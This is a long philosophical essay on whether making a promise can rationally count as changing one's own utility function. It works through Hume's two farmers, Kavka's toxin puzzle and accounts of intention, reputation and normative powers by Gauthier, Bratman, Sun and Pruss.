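# Promises as self-modification: can making a commitment rationally count as changing one's own utility function?

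## What problem does a promise pose for an agent that maximises utility?

An agent that maximises utility faces an old problem when it promises to do its part of a bargain after the other side has acted. By the time its turn comes, it already has what it wanted, and breaking its word may serve it better than keeping it. If the other side can see this coming, it won't act, and a bargain that would have left both better off never happens. One answer, from the philosophy of action and decision theory, is that a promise is a form of self-modification. Before promising, the agent would have preferred to walk away when its turn came, and afterwards it prefers to keep its word.

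Promises interest moral philosophers for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), people generally think promises impose unusual moral obligations, because the promiser owes the duty only to the person promised and seems to create it by an act of will. The source of this duty is a separate question from whether anyone will believe the promise. A promise is *credible* when others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep it. Even agents with no moral views would want to be able to make credible promises.

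### Utility functions and expected utility

Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for those the agent prefers more. If only the order of preference matters, any numbers in the right order will do, so 0, 3 and 5 represent the same preferences as 0, 1 and 100.

Once risk comes in, the gaps between the numbers have to mean something too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces the usual way of giving them meaning, which relies on lotteries, to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose an agent is comparing three outcomes, and the worst is given 0 and the best 5. The middle outcome's number depends on which lottery between the worst and the best the agent finds exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for sure. If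 that lottery has a 3/5 chance of the best outcome and a 2/5 chance of the worst, the middle outcome gets (3/5 × 5) + (2/5 × 0) = 3. This sum is the lottery's *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Roughly, the agent can compare any two options, its preferences never run in a circle, a small enough chance of a terrible outcome never rules out an option, and its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what they have in common.

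The zero point and unit of the numbers are arbitrary, so they describe the same preferences if we add 10 to all of them or double them all. They also can't be used to compare people. Two people may both give a holiday in Cardiff 1 and a holiday in Amsterdam 0, though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than Amsterdam.

A *straightforward maximiser* is an agent that at each moment picks the action with the highest expected utility from then on. Promises pose a problem for such an agent mainly because it considers only future outcomes. It may remember a promise it made last week, but the promise gives it a reason to act only if something it cares about in those outcomes depends on the promise.

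### Utility is not welfare

Economists also use "utility" to mean how well a person's life goes. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that this double use has led to mistakes in economics and, more recently, in philosophy. In the technical sense, utility is whatever number represents what a person prefers, so her preferences maximise her utility by definition, whether or not she prefers what is good for her.

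Utility and good can differ even for a prudent person who cares only about her own good. Broome's example is a choice between one hour of a worthwhile activity for certain and a gamble with equal chances of two hours or none. The certain hour may well be better for her, since risk itself may be bad. But the technical scale is defined so that a gamble's utility equals its expected utility, so if she prefers the certain hour, its utility must be more than halfway between that of no hours and that of two. The scale then represents her preferences accurately but does not measure her good by the number of hours.

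The gap widens when people act on principle. In a 1977 essay quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about the torture of others makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and it affects your own welfare. If you feel no worse off but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) points out that Sen's criticism of rational choice theory depends on distinguishing these two motives from each other and from narrow self-interest.

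*Amartya Sen's commitments* describes someone who acts on commitment as choosing an outcome that she does not subjectively prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the selfishness of utility functions as a common misconception, because an agent can rank outcomes partly by whether it lied to bring them about, or by any other moral feature. These views disagree less than they seem to, because "prefer" is used in two senses. From here on, "utility" means the ranking that guides an agent's choices, and "welfare" means how well things go for the agent.

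The distinction matters for promises because "the promise changed her utility function" can mean either that she now prefers to keep her word or that breaking it would now be bad for her, whatever she prefers.

### Two farmers and a harvest

The standard example comes from *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two farmers have corn that ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither feels any kindness for the other or trusts him to return a favour. Hume wrote that both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

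David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retells the story with details that rule out easy solutions. The early farmer's crop will be ready next week, and the late farmer's a week after that. The early farmer needs help first and offers to help in return. But he is selling his farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone from the district again, so he has no future dealings or reputation to protect. He doesn't care how the late farmer fares. He is also a poor liar, and she is a good judge of sincerity, so he can't bluff.

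The early farmer would like to give what Gauthier calls an *assurance*, which is more than a statement of intention but less than a promise with its full moral weight. Gauthier thinks the assurances worth keeping are those that leave the speaker better off if kept than if never given, and the farmer's would be one.

Gauthier ranks the outcomes without putting numbers on them, but the following numbers keep his ranking. Getting help with the harvest raises a farmer's utility by 5, and giving help lowers it by 2.

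| What happens | Early farmer | Late farmer |
|---|---|---|
| She helps, and he keeps his promise | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| She helps, and he breaks his promise | 5 | −2 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Each column is a scale of its own, so the two 3s don't show that the farmers gain equally.

We can predict what two straightforward maximisers will do by reasoning backwards from the second week. If the late farmer has already helped, the early farmer can help her and end with 3, or stay at home and end with 5. Nothing he does can undo her help, so he stays at home. The late farmer can foresee this in the first week, when she has to decide. Helping would leave her with −2 and refusing with 0, so she refuses. The early farmer can foresee her refusal too, so he knows that his promise will not get him her help. Both end with 0, although both could have had 3 by helping each other.

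If the late farmer thinks the early farmer will keep his word with probability p, helping him has an expected utility of 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2. This is above zero whenever p is more than 2/5, so she would do well to help even a man who keeps his promises half the time. The deal fails because she knows he is a straightforward maximiser, and for such an agent in his position p is zero.

The early farmer's preferences are the same in both weeks. He ranks free help above mutual help and mutual help above no deal, so he wants the bargain in the first week and wants to break it in the second. His case therefore differs from weakness of will, as in the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the sirens' song would change what he wanted.

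The problem arises because the two farmers rank the outcomes differently, which can happen even if the farmer who stays at home isn't selfish in the ordinary sense. Gauthier notes that this farmer's aim could be that the world go as well as possible from his own perspective. Suppose he means to give every penny from his harvest to an orphanage that his neighbour, whose crop ripens later, cares nothing about. A day spent in her field is a day he can't spend working for the orphans, so he will still stay at home. If both farmers simply wanted the world to go as well as possible, and knew all the facts, they would agree on who should help whom.

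A more serious restriction is that the farmer has no reputation to protect. Hume's remedy was that a promise-breaker must expect never to be trusted again, and most real promisers will have to deal with their neighbours again. The example has the farmer retire to Florida to remove this remedy and test whether anything else could make him keep his word. People do sometimes deal with each other for the last time or break promises undetected, so the case is relevant to real life, but it is a poor guide to how often promises fail in practice.

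One might also reply that nothing has gone wrong here, because the early farmer does as well as someone like him can. He would do better if he cared about his neighbour or lied well, but he would also do better if he had stronger arms. Gauthier rejects this comparison. Weak arms limit what a person can do, whereas being rational means choosing among the things one can do, and the early farmer can walk over and help. Gauthier concludes that if the farmer misses out on 3 only because he is so good at acting on his reasons, he must be mistaken about what his reasons are.

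That seems too quick. The late farmer responds to a prediction about him, and other people's predictions are as much a part of his circumstances as his arms are. But Gauthier correctly identifies what is odd, which is that the early farmer would be better off, by his own ranking, if he were an agent who would help.

### The promise as a change in the agent

He could become one by changing his surroundings, for instance by leaving his horse with the late farmer until he has done his share. An outside arrangement like this, which removes or penalises the option of breaking one's word, is called a *commitment device*. Gauthier grants that such arrangements are sometimes possible but calls them a dodge, and expects them to be more burdensome than a simple assurance. His own solution is to change how the farmer deliberates while keeping his aim the same. The remaining possibility is to change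 what the farmer wants, which is what the proposal that promising is self-modification involves. In *self-modification*, an agent changes its own later motives or way of choosing rather than its surroundings.

People who describe promises as self-modification may be making either of two claims. The weaker one appears in an online discussion of what the term should cover. One commenter observed that making a promise could qualify, since the promiser presumably behaves differently afterwards than it otherwise would have, and that learning a fact about the world could qualify for the same reason.

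The addition shows how little the weak claim establishes. A farmer who hears a forecast of hail and starts cutting today acts differently because he has learned something, but nobody would conclude that he wants something new. A reply in the same discussion proposed limiting the term to structural changes other than changes in belief or memory, which would exclude the change the forecast causes. Whether it would also exclude a promise depends on what promising changes in the promiser besides adding a memory of the promise.

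The word "presumably" raises a further difficulty. If the early farmer is a straightforward maximiser, saying "I promise" makes no difference to what he does in the second week, because he still faces the same choice between 3 and 5. So the weak claim is true only of agents whose choices are already influenced by promises, and the late farmer needs to know what that influence is.

The strong claim is that a promise changes the utility function itself. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) states this explicitly in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, as part of what he calls a simplistic model. When an agent makes a commitment, the outcomes in which it breaks that commitment drop in utility, and all the others keep the utility they had. The size of the drop is the *breach penalty*. In the harvest case, any breach penalty above 2 makes breaking the promise worth less than 3 to the early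 farmer, so he prefers to help. The late farmer foresees this and helps him first, and both end with 3.

Pruss seems to mean welfare as well as preference by "utility". In a comment under the post he writes that failing to fulfil a commitment is "simply constitutive of lesser wellbeing", even without feelings of guilt. He also remarks that an agent who lowered his utility function by the same amount everywhere would be less well off no matter what happened. If utility only represents preferences, lowering it uniformly changes nothing, since the zero point is arbitrary. If utility includes welfare, though, a loss of welfare will keep the early farmer honest only if he prefers to avoid it.

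How much the weak and strong claims differ depends on what a preference is. Many economists equate preferences with dispositions to choose. On that view, an agent that chooses differently without having learned anything relevant has different preferences by definition, and the strong claim follows with almost no further argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The strong claim could then be false even of someone who reliably keeps his promises, because something other than a new preference might explain why he keeps them.

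Taken in this second way, the strong claim raises three questions.

1. *Is the change possible?* Hume thought that people can "no more change our own sentiments, than the motions of the heavens". He was writing about moral feeling, but the doubt carries over. It is hard to see how the early farmer could make himself prefer a day in someone else's field merely by announcing that he will spend it there.
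2. *Is it rational?* Suppose that a pill would do the job. The farmer's present preferences rank mutual help above no deal, so they favour taking it. They would favour even more a pill that wore off as soon as the late farmer had finished her work, provided that she couldn't tell the difference. And once he has new preferences, it isn't obvious whether he should judge the exchange by them or by the ones he gave up.
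3. *Does it describe promising well?* A change of this kind could be both possible and rational without being what people do when they give their word.

There are reasons to doubt the last of these, because a person can change his utility function without promising and may be able to promise without changing it. A farmer who swallowed the pill in secret would have a new utility function, but he would have promised nothing to anyone, and the farmer with the later harvest would have gained no right to his help. Hume observed that people can bind themselves with no desire to perform, or even with an open aversion to it. And a farmer who has always hated breaking his word may need no new preferences when he promises, because he already ranks breaking his word low and the promise makes failing to help an instance of it.

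## Can a rational agent intend to keep a promise it will later have reason to break?

The early farmer can't bluff, so his promise will get him help only if he means it, and to mean it he must at least intend to keep it. His problem therefore starts in the first week, when he has to intend to spend a day in her field while knowing that he will do better at home when the day comes.

The farmer probably cannot intend to keep his promise to help. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday arranges the rest of her weekend around the flight. If she were sure that on Sunday she would see no point in going, and would therefore stay, we would hardly say she intended to go. The farmer seems to be in the same position if he is sure he will have no reason to help and knows he acts only on reasons.

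### The toxin puzzle

The standard thought experiment comes from Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you have every reason to trust will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before you are due to drink the toxin. You don't have to drink it to get paid, and you are free to change your mind.

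You would happily put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, but by the afternoon drinking can't affect whether you have the money. If you realize this at midnight, you will expect not to drink, so you won't intend to. You also can't plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, because a person with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

In the story, your son suggests giving yourself a separate incentive. You could promise to drink the toxin to someone who would never release you from the promise, sign a contract that gives all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't drink it, or even hire a hitman. The billionaire's contract forbids all of this, and also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or arranging to forget the relevant facts. Kavka assumes that a promise to another person would supply an incentive, but this is in doubt for the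 early farmer.

Otherwise the two cases match closely. The late farmer's help corresponds to the million, her ability to judge sincerity to the scanner, and the day of work in her field to the toxin. You prefer money without illness to money with illness, and money with illness to neither, just as the other farmer prefers free help (5) to mutual help (3) and mutual help to no deal (0). But the billionaire loses nothing if you don't drink, whereas the late farmer loses a day's work if she isn't helped in return. The toxin puzzle therefore separates the question about intention from any duty to the other party.

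Kavka explains this by taking intentions to be dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. If intentions were instead commands we give ourselves, you would only need to issue the command at midnight. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink. Kavka concludes that we can't intend whatever we like, just as we can't believe whatever we like, though at one point he allows that intending to drink might only be extremely difficult.

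Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in numbered steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. What you do tomorrow afternoon can't affect whether you have won the money.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a substantial reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. You can't intend to do something if you rightly believe that you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
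5. So you can't form the intention, and you can't win.

Steps 1 and 3 are part of the story, so anyone who thinks you can win has to reject either step 2, about your reasons for drinking, or step 4, about what intending requires.

### Does intending require a reason to act?

The philosopher Alfred Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, attacks step 4 with the example of Ted, who could win the million although he has no more reason to drink the toxin than you have. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-lethal toxin that comes near him, by trickery or in his sleep if necessary. When the billionaire produces the vial, Ted knows he will drink it and can control only whether he does so on purpose. He decides to drink it in a milkshake at 12:01. He never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, and he will have no reason to give this one up, since he will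 be ill either way. So he goes to bed confident of his million.

Mele concludes that the rest of us lack an expectation about our own behaviour. An ordinary person who is sure she will have no reason to drink is also sure she won't try to, and nobody can, at least consciously, intend to do what she is sure she won't try to do.

Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, agrees that Ted can win but thinks that Mele's explanation is incomplete. He distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an action, from motivating reasons, which explain it by what moved the agent. Weak-willed people form intentions that they consider unjustified, so intending can't require a normative reason. On his view, an agent can't intend an act if she believes she will have no motive that could explain it. Ted's motive, though odd, is that he has formed the intention and has no reason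 to revoke it. You would have a reason to revoke yours, because you could still avoid the illness.

This disagreement matters more to the theory of intention than to the farmer, who can't intend to help on either account while he expects to stay at home. On Mele's explanation, he lacks the grounds for expecting to turn up that he needs to form the intention. The late farmer needs the same grounds before she will help him. A firm habit of keeping his word would supply them, wherever the habit came from, but a straightforward maximiser has no such habit. If an evil genius were going to drag him to the field regardless, he would have a commitment device and wouldn't need to promise.

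### When is it reasonable not to reconsider?

People usually carry out their intentions without going over the reasons again. Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, argues that this is often reasonable. We form intentions in advance because we may not have time to deliberate later, and because we need to coordinate with other people and with our own later activities. Intentions would be of little use for these purposes if we kept reconsidering them.

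Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and you arrive to find that the tickets cost more than you expected. If you reconsidered, you might choose the concert. But reconsidering takes effort and would mean rearranging other plans, and this trouble may outweigh the gain. In that case you can reasonably see the play, even though you would have chosen the concert if you were deciding afresh. Since people rarely deliberate about whether to deliberate, Bratman mostly assesses their habits of reconsidering, by how well those habits serve them in the long run.

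This gives promise-keeping some support without adding any new wants. A farmer with the right habits might walk over to his neighbour's field in the second week without asking whether he benefits. On the earlier numbers, breaking his promise gains him 2, so it makes sense not to reconsider if he would lose more than 2 by reconsidering. That could easily be true of a promise to return a book on the way to work, but it is less likely when keeping the promise means a day's labour or a day's illness.

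A further difficulty is that Bratman's defence is for people who carry on without deliberating, whereas the farmer and the toxin-drinker have both weighed the outcomes in advance. Bratman limits his defence because he doesn't want anyone to follow a rule for its own sake when breaking it would plainly be better. He conjectures that an unrestricted version, suggested by the philosopher Edward McClennen, may be more suitable for designing an artificial planner than for reflective people.

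Bratman later proposed that, roughly, you shouldn't form an intention that you now believe you should rationally abandon when the time comes. Holton quotes and discusses this principle in his lecture notes, *Strength of Will* (2009), and separates two versions of it. On the strong version, you shouldn't form an intention if you believe that you ought to drop it *were you to reconsider*. On the weak version, you shouldn't form it if you believe that you ought to reconsider *and* drop it. A man who expects to keep his word out of a reasonable, unreflective habit can satisfy the weak version but violate the strong one, so the choice between them matters for promises. Intending to drink the toxin violates both, because reconsidering would take a moment and save you a day of pain.

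Bratman thinks a person may sometimes rationally stick to her plan even after reconsidering it. His example in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005) is someone who allows herself one glass of wine at dinner because she wants to work afterwards. Halfway through dinner, she briefly prefers a second glass. Her policy has a presumption in its favor, which a clear present preference would normally override. But she knows she would later regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it, and this counts against her preference.

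The prospect of regret won't lead you to drink the toxin, because you will have nothing to regret if you have the million and avoid the illness. The farmer who has moved to Florida won't regret breaking his promise either, because he doesn't care how his old neighbour fares.

Holton raises a problem for using regret to test commitments, though. Yuri is in love with both Tonia and Lara, and vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with. Everyone involved can see that he should stick to one vow, since his changes of heart are destroying everyone's trust. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret breaking it, and if he is discontented, he won't be glad he kept it. So a lack of regret doesn't show that breaking one's word was rational. Unlike the farmer, however, Yuri himself gains from being constant.

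### The best available plan

Gauthier rejects step 2. As Levy reconstructs his argument, you should compare whole courses of action. You get nothing if you never intend to drink, and a million dollars and a day's illness if you intend to drink and do. Intending to drink and then changing your mind would be better still, but nobody can adopt that as a plan. So the best plan you can adopt includes drinking. Gauthier thinks you should carry out the plan unless you now expect that doing so would leave you worse off than if you had never adopted it, which is also his test for assurances. You are a million dollars ahead, so you should drink, and at midnight you can foresee that you will.

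Levy replies that comparing plans doesn't settle which actions are rational. Gauthier calls the plan rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative plan. By the same standard, drinking is irrational, because it has a worse outcome than not drinking. Gauthier therefore has to show that a rational plan makes each of its parts rational, and Levy finds no argument for this. Believing it might be useful, but that doesn't make it true. Levy is willing to accept that a rational plan can contain an irrational step.

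His appeal to the same standard isn't neutral, because he and Gauthier disagree about whether to judge each action separately. But he is right that the million doesn't decide the matter. It shows that it pays to be someone who will drink, which Kavka can accept.

The dispute bears on a common criticism of rational choice theory, that people who follow it satisfy their preferences less well than they would by following some other theory. Fumagalli (2021) defends the theory in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*. He agrees with Gauthier that one should judge an intention by the payoffs of the whole course of action, including those already received. But he denies that everyone can rationally form the intention to drink, because whether a person can depends on how much control she has over her intentions.

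Fumagalli's best example replaces the toxin with money. You will get the million if tonight you intend to hand back one dollar after you receive it. If rationality requires us to consider only payoffs still to come, no rational agent could form this intention, which he finds absurd. He answers the objection that a dollar is too little to count as a loss by saying that we can raise the sum until it does.

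The example works better for people than for straightforward maximisers. Most of us would hand back the dollar because we would rather lose it than feel shabby, so we already have a small breach penalty. Fumagalli allows for this by letting the payoffs include such feelings. Once they do, the maximiser has nothing left to gain by handing the money back, and even a tiny loss is enough reason to keep it.

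Fumagalli also treats the inability to form such intentions as an empirical limitation. He argues that if you have any chance of forming one, a large enough prize makes it rational to try. That may well be true of people, who have imperfect control over their own minds. But the straightforward maximiser can't form such intentions because of the way it chooses, and a bigger prize wouldn't change that. Fumagalli's defence therefore supports a version of rational choice theory on which past payoffs count, but doesn't solve the early farmer's problem.

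### Promising oneself

Kavka also briefly mentions promising yourself that you will drink. He allows that this might work for certain strange people who are too proud ever to release themselves from such a promise, but he supposes that you are not one of them.

The recipient of a promise can normally release the person who made it. When you promise yourself something, you are both promiser and recipient, so you can release yourself as soon as the money arrives. The early farmer can't do this, because only the late farmer can release him and she doesn't want to. Because the toxin puzzle bans promises to others, it makes commitment look harder than it is for most promisers. But this doesn't help a straightforward maximiser unless it cares whether anyone has released it.

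Levy considers the argument that intending to drink the toxin amounts to a promise to yourself, which you are then obliged to keep. He answers that the obligation can't be moral, since you made the promise only to get rich and would wrong nobody by breaking it. At most it is a practical obligation to look after your overall interests, and once you have the money, you serve those interests better by not drinking.

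Angela Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, is more optimistic about what people can do by resolving. She starts from Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a gambler who resolves to quit and finds the next day, at the gaming table, that his resolution has melted away. He now thinks he ought to play, so he isn't acting against his own judgement. According to Sun, his mistake is overlooking the additional reason not to gamble that his resolution gave him.

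Sun compares resolutions to promises. If I promise to collect you from the airport, you can plan your day around it. If you resolve to watch only one episode of a television series, you can likewise plan to write afterwards. Two leading theories explain why promises give us reasons. One appeals to the expectations that promises create, and the other to our interest in having authority over what people do. Sun argues that on both theories, resolutions should give us reasons too.

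Philosophers often object that this makes reasons too easy to create. Broome, for example, finds it implausible that someone with no reason to do a thing could acquire one merely by deciding to do it. Sun points out that nobody makes this complaint about promises. She also holds that resolutions differ in weight. If you resolve to watch television when you know you should be finishing a manuscript, you gain a reason to watch, but one too weak to make watching rational.

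A resolution to drink the toxin looks like one of the weak ones. You would be making it to give yourself a reason to do something you otherwise have most reason to avoid, which is close to what Sun describes as abusing the power. That reason might be enough to make you hand back a dollar, but hardly enough to make you accept a day of pain.

On the other hand, Sun suggests as a rule of thumb that we shouldn't reopen a resolution because of the circumstances we made it to withstand, and your reluctance to be ill is one of those. But she proposes this for cases of temptation, in which the resolution protects something the person wants on the whole. You wanted only the money, and even at midnight you had no desire to drink the toxin.

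Sun also observes that keeping resolutions earns us credibility with ourselves, which makes later resolutions more effective. Even a straightforward maximiser would count that as a benefit. But this is Hume's point about reputation applied to a single person, and has the same limit, since someone who expects never to need another resolution has no reason to protect that credibility.

### What if you wanted to drink?

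Kavka's strange people, who never release themselves from a promise, could win the million. They would rather be ill for a day than break their word to themselves, so their utility functions differ from yours. If you could acquire their pride before midnight, or a desire to drink the toxin that was stronger than your aversion to being ill, you would expect to have a reason to drink it. You could then intend to drink it just as you intend to have lunch, and you would go through with it. Your welfare would still suffer for a day, but you would prefer to drink the toxin.

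This evades Kavka's puzzle. He asked whether you can intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do, and after the change you would expect to have a reason. Mele's version explicitly rules this out, because the billionaire pays only if you are convinced at midnight that you will have no reason to drink. Kavka's own rules would probably exclude the obvious methods too, since they forbid using a hypnotist to implant the intention, and a pill that implants a preference is not very different.

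The late farmer sets no such rules. She wants help with her harvest and does not care whether the early farmer comes because he has found a clever way to intend it or because he now hates breaking his word. Changing his preferences would therefore solve his problem, if he could do it. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh has defended exchanging one's preferences for more useful ones, which he calls *preference revision*. But the early farmer may have as much trouble wanting to help as he had intending to. Her help in the first week gives him an excellent reason to acquire the desire, but he still sees nothing attractive about a day in her field.

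## What does a promise change: wants, consequences or reasons?

If the early farmer's promise is to be any use, it must make him more likely to help in the second week. He may now want to help, which is the strong claim. Or he may want the same things as before but have more to lose by staying at home. Many philosophers would say that neither change is necessary, because a promise gives him a reason to help regardless of what he wants or stands to lose.

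### Can willing something make you want it?

Hume took up this question in the same section of the *Treatise* as the harvest story. He argued against the view that promises would bind even people who had never lived in a society and had no shared customs. If they did, Hume reasoned, something in the promiser's mind would have to create the obligation, and he looked for it by elimination.

A resolution to act isn't enough. Rachel Cohon (2006), in *Hume on Promises and the Peculiar Act of the Mind*, points out that someone who resolves to see a film and then changes her mind has violated no duty. A desire to act isn't necessary, because we can bind ourselves to do things we openly dislike. Nor can the promiser be willing the act itself, since on Hume's view we can only will what we are doing now, and a promise concerns the future. That leaves willing the obligation, which fits the way people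 talk when they say that their own consent binds them. Hume thought this was absurd. In Cohon's reconstruction, his argument is roughly this:

1. A person has an obligation to do something when anyone who considered the matter disinterestedly would disapprove of his not doing it.
2. So a new obligation requires a new sentiment of disapproval.
3. Nobody can create a sentiment merely by willing it.
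4. So nobody can create an obligation merely by willing it.

The argument is about moral disapproval, but Hume connected disapproval with what people want. He held that an act can be a natural duty only if people have some motive for it besides the sense of duty, such as a father's affection for his children. So he challenged his opponents to show that promising involves a special act of the mind, and that this act gives rise to "an inclination to perform, distinct from a sense of duty". That is very nearly the strong claim, and Hume presumed that nobody could prove it.

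Cohon explains how unusual such an inclination would have to be. Benevolence moves us to help people, and love of our children moves us to look after them, but the things people promise to do have nothing in common. They may benefit the promiser, a credit card company, a man who will use the money to ruin himself, or nobody at all. The inclination would have to arise when someone promises and be able to attach to any act. A breach penalty does this by design, but being able to write one down doesn't show that anyone has such an inclination.

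Step 3 is hard to deny if we read it narrowly, but people can act to change how they feel about an activity. Cohon gives the example of a woman who enjoys playing the piano and makes it unpleasant by pouring a disgusting liquid on the keys. Hume didn't need to deny this, since he claimed only that willing is not enough by itself. His theory also allows for slower changes. As Cohon interprets it, a parent who lacks affection for her children may disapprove of herself for this and try to develop the affection by looking after them.

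The farmer has a week or two, which is probably too short for that kind of cultivation. The piano example is a better model, though it doesn't support the strong claim. The liquid doesn't change the player's tastes. She already disliked filth, and playing now involves touching it. Similarly, a promise doesn't change the tastes of a farmer who has always hated breaking his word, but staying at home now involves breaking it.

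Hume's argument also leaves open whether speaking has effects that willing lacks. The act of giving your word aloud to someone who is counting on you might cause you to care about keeping it. Whether it does is a question about human psychology that we can't settle by reflecting on the will. But the argument does rule out the farmer making himself care just by meaning his words, however strongly he means them.

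The part about motives is weaker. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, objects that Hume first treats vice as whatever causes disapproval and then as a defect in the mind. Mattey points out that we would disapprove of a father who neglected his children, and this seems to be enough to make neglect a vice. If so, an act might be a duty even if nobody were naturally inclined to do it, and a person could keep his promises simply because he thought he ought to.

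### The penalty of never being trusted again

Hume's own account of promises leaves people's passions as they are. He thought only an omnipotent being could cure human selfishness and ingratitude. Moralists and politicians can at most give "a new direction to those natural passions", by teaching us that we satisfy them better indirectly. People notice that they would all gain by exchanging services at different times, so they adopt a form of words to distinguish such deals from favours between friends. Anyone who uses the words expresses a resolution and accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to perform. Cohon compares the promiser's eligibility for trust to a security deposit, which he forfeits if he breaks his word.

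We can add the deposit to the earlier numbers. Suppose that the early farmer is staying in the district after all, and that being trusted in later years is worth T to him. If he helps, he ends with 3 + T. If he stays at home, he gets 5 now but loses T if his neighbours find out, which has probability q. His expected utility from staying at home is then 5 + (1 − q)T, so he does better to help whenever qT is more than 2. If T is 10, a one-in-four chance of discovery is enough to make helping the better choice.

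His utility function stays the same throughout. He still ranks free help above mutual help, other things being equal, but after the promise other things are no longer equal. An expected loss of trust worth more than 2 has the same effect on his choice as a breach penalty of more than 2, so the two are easy to confuse. Unlike the breach penalty, the loss of trust disappears if the neighbours can't find out or if he will never need them again.

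In Gauthier's version of the harvest T is zero, because the farmer is leaving for Florida. A known final harvest can also undermine promises in earlier years. Suppose that two straightforward maximisers can deal only with each other, and both know that one of them will retire in ten years. In the tenth year he would break his promise, so she won't help him. Since she will refuse in the tenth year whatever he does in the ninth, he has no trust to lose in the ninth year and would break his promise then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so they never help each other. Hume's penalty does depend on the promiser still having something to lose in the future, but it works better in practice than this example suggests, because real neighbours seldom know when their last deal will be and most have other people to deal with.

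It also needs people to hear about the breach. The course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) point out that in a larger society most people won't know if you break a promise. Hume therefore added a second stage, in which "a sentiment of morals concurs with interest". Cohon explains how this would happen. We sympathise with the victims of broken promises and come to disapprove of breaking promises in general. Parents and politicians then reinforce this feeling until people disapprove of every breach, including those that would serve their own interests.

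Hume's theory does include a change in what people want, but their upbringing causes it. The change takes years and is complete before the grown farmer makes his first bargain.

In the chapter *Hume on Promising and Self-Obligation* (2025), Cohon argues that although Hume denied that a mental act could create an obligation, he still took promising to be an intentional act of obligating oneself, performed by speaking. Once there is a convention of promising, a speaker can change the community's sentiments about a particular action. Before the early farmer speaks, nobody in the district minds whether he spends the second week at home, but afterwards they would disapprove if he did. Radcliffe (2025), in the *Introduction* to the same volume, explains that on this reading Hume constructed his convention theory to make self-obligation possible.

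This reading brings Hume nearer to the idea that a promise changes sentiments, but most of those sentiments belong to other people. If the farmer shares them, he will disapprove of himself for staying at home. The farmer in the example doesn't, so his neighbours' disapproval is just one more consequence to him, and he won't face it once he is in Florida.

In a 2022 post, *Utilitarianism, egoism and promises*, Pruss argues that a promise is of no use between people who neither feel such disapproval nor fear it, even when nobody would gain by breaking it. In his example, Alice and Bob are perfect amoral egoists who know everything about each other's tendencies. They go into separate booths and each raise a hand, and both get a prize if they raise the same one. Beforehand they promise each other to raise the right hand. Pruss calls the promise "simply irrelevant". Alice would raise her right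 hand if she expected Bob to, but a promise from someone who doesn't care about promises gives her no reason to expect it. He reaches the same conclusion about perfect utilitarians, and suggests that such agents would do well to brainwash or hypnotise themselves into keeping promises.

That seems more drastic than Alice and Bob need. If they had a habit of doing whatever they last agreed on, each would do best to follow it as long as the other did, and neither would have to care about promises. The farmers have a harder problem, because the early farmer would gain 2 by breaking any such habit.

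### Owing a day's work

The early farmer might have an obligation to help even if his promise has changed neither his wants nor his prospects. One explanation is that people have *normative powers*, which let them create an obligation directly by declaring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who describes these as abilities to change duties and rights by acts intended to change them. He thinks we have these abilities because having them is valuable. Being able to bind ourselves gives us more control over our lives and makes it easier to cooperate.

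David Owens thinks promises also serve another interest. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to decide whether you drive me, and I may want this right for its own sake, as well as wanting to know what you will do. In the harvest case, the promise would give the late farmer authority over one day of the early farmer's second week. The early farmer would owe her that day even if he ranked the outcomes exactly as before and moved to Florida the next morning.

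Another of Pruss's cases, from March 2024, helps to separate this authority from what the promisee wants. Alice has to repay a small loan today. The lender feels guilty about the times he has let her down, and he secretly wants her to fail him for once, even if he loses the money. Alice knows this, but it doesn't excuse her from paying, because whatever the lender wishes, he hasn't decided to release her.

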